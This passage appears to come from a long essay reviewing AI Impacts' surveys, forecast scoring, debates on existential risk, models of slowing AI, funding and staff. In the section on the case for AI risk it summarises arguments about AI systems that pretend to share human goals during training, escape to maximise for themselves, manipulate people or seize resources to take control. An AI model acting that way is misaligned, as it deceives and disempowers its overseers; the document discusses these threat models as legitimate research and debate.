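For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 70 years in one version of the question, but only a 10% chance within 50 years in the other.

Adamczewski wanted to know how far the published dates also depend on the analysis. He changed three parts of the calculation:

- He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that always pass through all three of a person's answers.
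- For each future year, he took the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the mean.
- He treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving both equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
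| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for even odds of full automation is six years earlier than the published one.)

The new curves made almost no difference, because most of the old ones fitted acceptably and the bad fits hardly affected the total. Some of the old curves did fit very badly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve turned this into 99.98%.

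The choice between mean and median matters a great deal because researchers are so divided. Suppose six people in ten put the chance of full automation by some future year near zero and four put it near 100%. The mean is about 40%, but the median is near zero. If two of those six put the chance by a later year near 100%, the mean rises to about 60% and the median to nearly 100%. The median therefore starts lower and climbs faster. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents give full automation a low probability for centuries to come.

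Pooling is the more debatable step, because a date between two such different answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either of them. Adamczewski defends it on practical grounds, arguing that if AI Impacts publishes two dates, people will choose the one they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is much earlier, and one gave both.

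AI Impacts recommended the new analysis to its readers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A LessWrong post drew a stronger conclusion in its title, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is true for anyone who had heard only the 2047 estimate. But Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was, so neither 2047 nor 2073 can be taken as the experts' real opinion.

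His most useful advice is to report a range of years instead of a single one, along with how much the experts disagree. He would say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2012 claim that AI experts predict no better than anyone else came from a misread spreadsheet, though critics still cite it. A better test is to score the forecasts that experts made in AI Impacts' own surveys.

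Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks with what happened. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones to be reached by early 2023 and that ten had been. He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The experts scored 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

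The experts' forecasts scored only a little better than always saying 50%, but they weren't clearly too early or too late overall. The score would have been worse, at 0.26, if the experts had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner. Levermore had to judge for himself whether each task had been done, and he could count only public achievements.

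Later respondents predicted later dates than the 2016 respondents did for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

The 2023 forecasts already look too cautious in mathematics and programming. One milestone was matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Judging by its place in the published ranking, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by some time in the early 2030s. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The model had far more computing time than a student has, but the milestone doesn't rule that out.

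Respondents expected to wait about as long for a system that could find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source program without human help. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and supplied patches for 11 of them. That seems to meet the standard about six years or more before respondents expected.

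A third forecast can't be scored yet. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list within about seven years, which means by about 2030. The forecast is also hard to judge, since a book can be good enough for the list without getting there, and publishers might not reveal that a machine had written it.

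The fourth milestone, building a payment website, had at least even odds of arriving by 2028 and has probably arrived early as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a system can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. A complete payment site may take a programmer longer than that, but AI Impacts counts a task as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a system that does it.

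These are four of the 39 tasks, and three are in fields where a computer can check much of the work, which makes it easier to train AI on them. So they are poor evidence about tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found experts underestimating progress, in this case while it was still collecting their answers. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked a panel to predict the best result on METR's measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. When METR added the Mythos result on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, the record had already risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. One strong model can make any short-term forecast badly wrong, and this panel isn't AI Impacts' sample,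 but the error is in the same direction as the ones on mathematics and security.

The same panel gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. In a survey more than a year earlier, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI, which includes physical tasks and has to cost less than a person. The panel thus gave a later date for what looks like an easier target, so recent success or failure at predicting benchmark results is a poor guide to which group's date is closer to the truth.

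Nobody can score the extinction estimates in this way. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the question carefully before answering, and would rather see money go to research on each risk. Grace largely accepts that the numbers are rough. She defends collecting them because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers disprove that even if they are all bad forecasts. The answers are much less useful for judging how large the risk is, and she too recommends "more dedicated analysis" over acting on the exact figures.

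## What did it publish on whether AI is dangerous and whether to slow it?

AI Impacts' surveys measure how many researchers worry about AI. Separately, it examined whether they have good reason to worry, in interviews and essays that rely much more on argument than its pages on cotton gins and computer prices do. It began in 2019 by interviewing people who were fairly hopeful.

### Interviews with optimists

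In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) describes conversations that she, Robert Long and other AI Impacts researchers had with Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. The interviewers had planned to ask only why these five were relatively optimistic about the safety of advanced AI, but the conversations also covered AI timelines, whether current techniques could lead to AGI, and what safety researchers should be doing.

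Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, according to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up. He also thought that systems would become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful, because they would rely on features of the world that people use too.

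Christiano, Gleave and Hanson broadly agreed with him on three points. They hadn't found the traditional arguments for AI risk convincing, and they thought sudden jumps in progress unlikely. They expected the safety problem to be easier to solve once people had more evidence about powerful systems. They also expected machine learning researchers to try to solve it when that evidence arrived.

The last two points depend heavily on the first, since a sudden jump would leave little time to learn from weaker systems. "Optimist" is also a relative term here, since Shah's 90% leaves a 10% chance that things go wrong, no lower than the median risk in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, so the interviews can't show how common it was.

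### The case for AI risk and its gaps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the case for worrying about extinction ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) and then looked for holes in it. The argument has three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
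2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

AI Impacts advertised the post as sixteen weaknesses in the argument. Grace didn't rank them, but in 2023 she said on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that she felt most hopeful about the second step.

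People who defend that step often say that value is fragile, so a small error in copying it would be disastrous. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that learns every human value except a dislike of boredom, and so repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that leaving out boredom is like leaving the nose off a face, a mistake people make when drawing from memory, whereas AI systems that learn from many examples produce faces with noses. Such systems might learn values just as accurately, and people's values already differ somewhat.

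The podcast's hosts raised an objection from readers that if someone asks such a system for the *most* facelike image possible, the result looks less like a face. Grace thought people would then use the ordinary faces, but she accepted that a system which escaped and began maximising for itself would be worrying. In her post, she accepted that a system might only pretend to share human goals during training, in which case its real goals could be almost anything.

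On the first step, Grace distinguished systems that always do whatever best serves one overall goal from systems that tend to bring something about. A system that always maximises has a reason to seize any resource that would help, which makes most goals dangerous. But a machine with a huge set of habits could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. Employers often prefer staff who keep to their role, so buyers may not want maximisers either.

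The third step assumes that a machine more intelligent than a person can outcompete people. Grace returned to AI Impacts' 2018 suggestion that people owe their success largely to sharing what they learn, and added cooperation as another reason. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. She admitted that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which considerably weakens this argument.

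Grace also tried the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Companies pursue goals, their goals don't quite match human values, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. A defender who answers that companies consist of people, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough, has to add those points to the original argument and show that they don't apply to AI.

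Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that most of the gaps disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They count a system as goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, however it works inside. They argue that people will want AI to do things humanity can't yet do, such as preventing every disease. A system that succeeds must, almost by definition, find new methods, many of which involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes the objectives harder, since a party whose opponent uses AI to win elections needs an AI that can beat the opponent's.

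Jenner and Treutlein agreed that small errors in a machine's values are harmless if they are small everywhere. If its estimate of how good a situation is never differs from the true value by more than ε, the situation it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the true best. They worried about a machine that is nearly right in the simple situations people can judge but badly wrong in others. This is a good answer to the comparison with faces, because people have checked face generators mainly on ordinary faces.

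They were less convincing about power, arguing that people will keep building more capable systems until one can take over. A reader pointed out that the ability needed for a takeover also rises, as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to guard against others. One of the two agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can find and fix mistakes as they go, which Shah was counting on in 2019.

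Grace concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think disaster was overwhelmingly likely. In 2023 she said on the Hear This Idea podcast that her last rough calculation had put the chance of the world being destroyed at 19%, and that her estimate might have risen since. Covid had made her less confident that people would take sensible precautions, because many had refused even to wear masks.

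### Ten arguments and a test on the public

In August 2024, AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Grace and Nathan Young. They reduced each argument to a few numbered premises and followed it with counterarguments, a format close to the structured arguments the project had given up ten years earlier. They also tested the arguments on members of the American public, as Grace reports in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

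| Argument | Main idea | Success in raising people's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future others would hate | Highest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and spreads access to them | Highest |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to control | Highest |
| Second species | AI displaces people as people displaced other animals | Middle |
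| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue bad goals | Middle |
| Inferiority | People hand over decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work | Low |
| Large impacts | Anything with very large effects is likely to bring large risks | Low |
| Destructive competition | AI intensifies contests that harm everyone in them | Low |
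| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction a substantial chance | Lowest |

Grace and Young ran four polls with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Some people read a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

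In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, from a starting average of 24% and a median of 11%. If people were equally likely to move either way, chance would produce a gap this large perhaps one time in fifteen, so the overall effect is uncertain. The ranking of the arguments is even less certain, because only about 45 people read each one.

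The control result is a further reason for doubt. The control argument, about music, gave no reason to fear extinction and was the third worst at raising estimates, but it was the third best on the "compelling" scale. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. People also changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and they gave lower estimates when choosing from buttons marked with ranges.

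Counterarguments made a larger difference. In the first poll, Grace and Young listed some below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. A commenter suggested that expert opinion did so badly because the argument mentioned 5% as an example of what experts believe, which was lower than most people's own estimates and may have pulled them down. Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, and they are better evidence that persuasion is hard to measure than of which argument is best.

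An AI researcher replied to the list with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*. The researcher accepted that the risk was real but argued that it was far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue. Grace had already argued for considering slowing AI down.

### Does an AI race reward racing?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the obvious response of slowing it down. They would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet they thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. By slowing down, she meant reducing the general pace of progress, moving effort into safer kinds of AI, or halting some work until people could be confident it was safe. She tentatively guessed that some of this would be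 good, but her main claim was that it deserved serious thought.

The usual objection to slowing AI development is that AI is an arms race, so whoever slows down loses. Grace compared three simple games. In the arms race, a side that builds AI loses one unit, but if it builds alone it also takes ten units from the other side. In what she called the suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. In the last game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise works like the arms race. The table gives the payoff to one side.

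| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other side only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the other side does, building is better in the arms race and worse in the suicide race. At a 50% risk, each side does best by copying the other, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so.

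Grace worked out only the 50% case, but her payoffs also show what happens at other risks. If *p* is the chance of destruction, then:

building alone = 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 if neither side builds

both building = −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 if only the other side builds

In Grace's game, building is always better when *p* is below 45% and always worse when it is above 90%. Racing is therefore the better choice at 19%, her own later estimate, partly because extinction counts as no worse than losing the race. Grace says the numbers are made up. If extinction counted as a loss of 40 units instead of ten, holding back would be better even at 19%, provided the other side held back too. But if the other side is building anyway, building remains better however bad extinction is, because a second builder adds no danger in this game.

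She modeled that case in a spreadsheet where one side's safety work also helps the other. In her example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival is racing at full speed and has a 5% chance of spoiling the benefits even if its AI is safe. A side that puts everything into safety reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of that work carries over to the rival.

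The best choice is still to put everything into safety. By rough arithmetic, halving the 14% risk gains about seven percentage points, while letting the rival win for certain loses only about two and a half. This result depends on the rival using the safety work. If it used none, giving up the race would only ensure that an unsafe system won. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, but they do show that calling AI development a race isn't enough to determine what anyone should do.

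### Technologies people held back

Grace also listed exceptions to the common belief that it is futile to resist a valuable technology. They include nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

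A host of the podcast Hear This Idea pointed out that many such examples involve excessive caution about useful things, and asked whether people had ever slowed down something dangerous. Grace gave the example of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Some biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium, and others realised it might spread. Scientists agreed to a moratorium despite opposition from many colleagues. At a conference at Asilomar in California, they then set precautions for each class of experiment and banned the most dangerous class. Grace wasn't sure how dangerous the original experiments had been.

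She had also studied how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from Germany. Authors could send a paper to a journal to establish that they made the discovery first, and ask it to delay publication indefinitely. AI Impacts later ran a "technological temptations" project on technologies that people had declined to pursue despite the incentives.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace collected examples of it without counting the times it failed.

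### Objections to slowing down

Some critics thought that only the most careful developers would slow down, leaving the reckless ones ahead. Grace replied that having a careful developer win the race is little help if nobody knows how to make the system safe. She also objected to planning only for the United States, arguing that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in a good position to propose that both do so. In 2023 she suggested studying what would happen if America slowed down alone, since the sacrifice would make it believable that America thought the danger was real.

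Others doubted that anyone could enforce a slowdown. Grace answered that people often coordinate without a treaty because they have similar interests or fear disapproval. For example, she noted that people avoid eating sand without anyone enforcing a ban. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would slow AI development considerably, though she had little evidence. She wasn't worried about ignorant regulators, because clumsy rules often slow down whole industries. That is probably true, but they could also hold up safety research, which would waste some of the extra time.

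OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that in 2026 it paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Companies with strong commercial reasons to continue can therefore briefly pause part of their own work, but these cases don't show that rivals or governments would hold back together for years, or that doing so would make AI safer.

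The objection Grace found hardest to dismiss was that progress might surge after a pause. If laboratories stop training large models while hardware keeps getting cheaper, the next model could be a bigger jump than any before it. Shah, whose own optimism had depended on gradual progress, raised this objection to her essay. Grace wrote that the argument was plausible but could go either way, and that she knew of no decisive analysis.

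The size of the surge depends on what the pause covers. Epoch AI measured a 49% annual improvement in AI chips, so after a six-month pause the same money would buy about 22% more computing, which is not a large jump. But laboratories could also save up money and ideas, and these might matter more. Grace told Hear This Idea that a pause in training or releases might hide progress without slowing what drives it. She still signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because she thought a short pause would make a longer one more likely.

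### How environmentalism became partisan

If slowing AI depends on public support, it matters how a movement keeps that support. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024), AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied how American environmentalism lost much of its support from one side of politics. He found that it was more partisan than other issues, than environmentalism in other countries, and than it had been in earlier decades, so he concluded that the split hadn't been inevitable.

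In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger attributed the partisan split over environmentalism to particular people's choices. In the 1980s and early 1990s, climate scientists and environmentalists formed alliances with Democratic politicians and neglected Republicans, who were still receptive. Several flawed attempts at legislation followed in the 1990s, and fossil fuel companies took the opportunity to ally with Republicans. Heninger found that after the split, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and policy swung back and forth between presidents.

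For people who want to slow AI, the natural lesson is to look for allies in both parties early. But Heninger's evidence for his explanation of the split is weaker than his evidence that it happened. One reader, in a mock peer review titled *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, found the report interesting but would have recommended that an academic conference reject it for critical flaws. Comparing the United States with other countries can rule out causes they share, but it can't show whether the split came from the choices of a few activists or from something else peculiar to American politics at the time.

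## How did the organisation change, and who took up its work?

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the environmentalism report, is now one of 18 past contributors on AI Impacts' staff page. By late 2026 the page listed one researcher, Grace, and two people in support roles, one of them a freelance contractor. It gives no dates or reasons for the departures.

### From two founders to one researcher

AI Impacts has never been fully separate from MIRI. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, lists Grace as a MIRI research associate and AI Impacts as her project. MIRI still houses AI Impacts, which asks donors to make cheques out to MIRI and write "For AI Impacts" on them.

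The staff was always small and its size changed often. Four people shared the byline on the main page about historical jumps, and as many as seven worked for the project one summer. An AI Impacts page from 2021 or later lists three regular staff. By March 2022, when Grace (2022) published *Why work at AI Impacts?*, only two people worked full-time, apparently Grace and Rick Korzekwa, with some occasional helpers. She had an office in San Francisco, he worked from Berkeley, and the project hadn't had a consistent shared office in years. Grace was about to start hiring and hoped to return to at least four people soon.

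The hiring seems to have worked for a while. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has an entry titled *AI Impacts (Organisation)* that links to quarterly newsletters for the first half of 2023 and to a July 2023 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Heninger was still publishing with AI Impacts in 2024.

In the same year, people not listed on the staff page did much of the work on the blog. AI Impacts ran a competition with $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Grace had interviewed ten years earlier, announced the winners. Nathan Young wrote the list of ten arguments with Grace, and Ben Weinstein-Raun presented the reanalysis of the survey. More people therefore contribute than "one researcher" suggests, but the project probably now depends on Grace to find them.

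AI Impacts also moved its reference pages to a separate wiki. The wiki existed by 18 October 2022, when Grace last edited her user page, AI Impacts' *Katja Grace*. According to the AI Impacts homepage, most of the work from before 2023 is on the wiki. In her 2022 post, Grace listed the library of answers first when describing what AI Impacts was. The homepage now lists the survey first and puts the wiki after the blog and the longer reports. With one researcher, the project has hardly anybody to revise the pages, although a wiki makes them easier to revise.

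### The known grants

The table gives the grants with known amounts. Some of the figures are recommendations, which donors may not have paid in full.

| When | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 |
| 2016, 2018 and 2020 | Open Philanthropy, three grants | $182,000 |
| Late 2019 to early 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, three rounds | Over $450,000 |
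| September 2020 | EA Funds | $75,000 |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $546,000 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for two years | $620,000 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for the survey | $345,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $179,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $162,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grants list, *AI Impacts*, shows six grants totalling $1.51 million. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) dates one grant to June 2022, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the date of the survey grant.

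The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors, chiefly Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists its largest grant to AI Impacts. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that each evaluator states how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns allocating funds. This process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a grant doesn't mean that the evaluators as a group admired the project.

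From June 2022 to the end of 2023, AI Impacts was due to receive about $2.2 million, roughly three times its known earlier grants combined. That earlier total leaves out private donors and supporters whose amounts aren't known, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for any departures in 2023 or 2024, but a more plausible one for later departures, because the two-year grant would have run out in 2025. AI Impacts is also missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published lists of recommendations for 2024 and 2025, but those lists cover only "most" of them and don't show whether AI Impacts applied.

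An earlier version of the EA Forum entry lists a further $250,000 that a later version omits. It was a grant from the Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The edit history shows that the grant was added in mid-2022 and later removed, but gives no reason, so it isn't clear whether AI Impacts ever received the money or kept it. Both versions also give the total from Open Philanthropy as "over $180,000" as of July 2022, which leaves out a June 2022 grant that tripled the total.

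### Grace's case for understanding before acting

In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace divided work on AI risk into "understanding the situation" and "intervening", which includes technical safety research and attempts to influence policy. She thought one more person with general skills would probably do more good by improving understanding, though she sometimes thought this would do slightly less good than intervening. One reason was that so few people worked on understanding. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labour went into interventions.

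She mainly argued that the best intervention depends on facts nobody has established. If very advanced AI is five years away, people should plan for particular companies and officials and try to make systems like today's safe. If it is twenty years away, they have time for more basic research and should build relationships with institutions rather than individuals, who will have moved on. If it is a century away, improving how society handles dangerous technologies in general may be more useful than anything specific to AI. She applied the same reasoning to the speed of takeoff.

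She also argued that people who intervene don't necessarily learn whether they are helping. Someone who tries to get AI laboratories to collaborate will learn how laboratories make decisions and how to run a meeting between them, but very little about whether collaboration would make the future better. Research showing that AI wasn't very dangerous would also be valuable, since many capable people could then work on something else.

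Some people had suggested to Grace that there might be little left to research, because many writers had already given their opinions and the subject was still uncertain. She compared the subject with climate change, which an "army of climate scientists" has studied for decades and which nobody abandoned after twenty hobbyists had thought about it briefly. AI Impacts alone had listed about a hundred possible projects.

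The comparison shows convincingly how small the effort on AI was, but climate science is also a discouraging example, because governments were slow to act on its findings. Better understanding helps only if somebody with power uses it. Grace answered that people in such positions were already asking for help, and she named Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. She also claimed that this kind of research was where an extra person was most useful in 2022. That claim gets weaker as more people do the research, whichever organisation employs them, and she accepted that it was equally a reason to work at Open Philanthropy, in a university or at the forecasting site Metaculus.

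The project aimed to start with rough calculations, but Grace wrote that "we usually fail at this so far", because investigations tended to grow into large clusters of pages before any were published.

She also wrote that AI Impacts would try to establish whether AI was dangerous, and was unlikely to look for the best way to convince people that it was. By late 2026 the posts on its homepage included one called *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*. The blog has always been the place for opinions, so this doesn't strictly break the promise. But researchers who look up the organisers before deciding whether to answer the survey will see that title on the same page as the survey. That seems an unnecessary risk when the survey's response rate is falling.

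### Where former staff went

Several people who worked at AI Impacts later controlled more money or had more influence than the project had. Asya Bergal, who wrote the 2020 study of GPU prices, became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that had given AI Impacts its $75,000. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*).

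Daniel Kokotajlo was one of six evaluators in the round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). He later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $505,000 for the project. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $2,035,000, of which $500,000 depended on matching donations. The 2025 recommendation is larger than all six of Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Impacts combined. The 2025 list also includes $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman started to track what AI companies do about safety.

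These careers show that AI Impacts employed people whom funders came to trust. They are much weaker evidence that its research shaped what those people did next, because an interest in forecasting AI could lead someone both to work at AI Impacts and to start a forecasting group later. The connection is most visible in Kokotajlo's case. In June 2021 he advertised an AI Impacts workshop on "vignettes", short stories about how the future of AI might go, and the AI Futures Project is best known for a long story of this kind. But he may have brought the idea to AI Impacts rather than learned it there.

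### Who reports and reuses the survey

The survey has reached far more people than anything else the project has done. AI Impacts describes the paper on the 2016 round as the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017. But counts of discussion can be misleading. AI Impacts' introductory page ends with 36 automatic notices from other sites that have linked to it, and 28 of these come from a Scientific American article arguing that the survey exaggerates the risk, or from copies, translations and garbled rewrites of that article.

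*Katja Grace*, a favourable TIME profile published after the 2023 results, wrongly claims that AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research"; 70% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority than it had. Grace told the magazine that she doesn't enjoy running the survey but thinks people would be more wrong about researchers' opinions without it. She said anyone who listened only to the five loudest AI researchers on Twitter would get quite a different picture. The survey can meet the modest aim of correcting such impressions even if its forecasts turn out to be poor.

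Other researchers have also borrowed the questions. On 11 March 2026, Harvard hosted an event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, asked the audience both before and after Soares spoke for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes two changes to AI Impacts' wording. The audience had to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of entering a number.

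Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. In AI Impacts' own test of written arguments, the share of people who raised their estimate was only slightly larger than the share who lowered it. An hour with a speaker may persuade people better than a paragraph does, but the audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with him.

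The Harvard survey clearly reused AI Impacts' work, taking its 2023 results as a benchmark. But the new answer ranges made the comparison rougher than necessary. The lowest range was "under 5%" and the next was 5% to 20%, so AI researchers' median answer, 5%, falls on the boundary. MIRI houses AI Impacts, so the MIRI president's use of the question is weak evidence of how far the survey has spread. The 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence.

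### Later organisations and the same questions

Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute now study many of the things that AI Impacts once had to estimate.

| Question | AI Impacts | A later organisation |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is computing getting cheaper? | Collected prices for 352 GPUs up to 2020 | Epoch AI works out what the average dollar buys across 24 kinds of AI chip |
| Does AI progress jump? | Looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, few of them in AI | Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into one index |
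| What can AI do? | Asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible | METR gives AI systems software tasks and measures how long a task they can complete |
| What do experts expect? | Invites a large sample of researchers to each survey | The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts |

In the first three rows, the later organisation relies more on direct measurements of AI or the chips it uses. AI Impacts often had to use evidence from other technologies or people's opinions instead, partly because there was hardly any general-purpose AI to test in 2016. Where both kinds of evidence exist, the measurements are usually better, because a test like METR's records what a system did rather than what a survey respondent expected.

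The comparison is closer for expert opinion. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, about three times its grant for AI Impacts' survey. A panel can show whether the same people have changed their minds, which is hard to tell from AI Impacts' surveys because each uses a new sample. The institute also asks questions whose answers can be checked within months, so it can find out quickly how good its experts are. AI Impacts has asked many of the same questions since 2016, before large language models existed, and nobody can collect those early answers now.

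None of this shows that AI Impacts caused the later work. William Nordhaus and Hans Moravec tracked the price of computing long before AI Impacts did, so on that subject it was itself a successor. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, but he had handed the daily work of AI Impacts to Grace years earlier. A shared founder or subject is a reason to look for influence, but the evidence for it has to come from people who used the research.

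There is evidence of that kind on a smaller scale, since Sempere, Carey and Carlsmith all drew on AI Impacts' work. But Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, was AI Impacts' largest known funder, and Carey wrote as a guest on the project's own site, so both already had reasons to pay attention to it.
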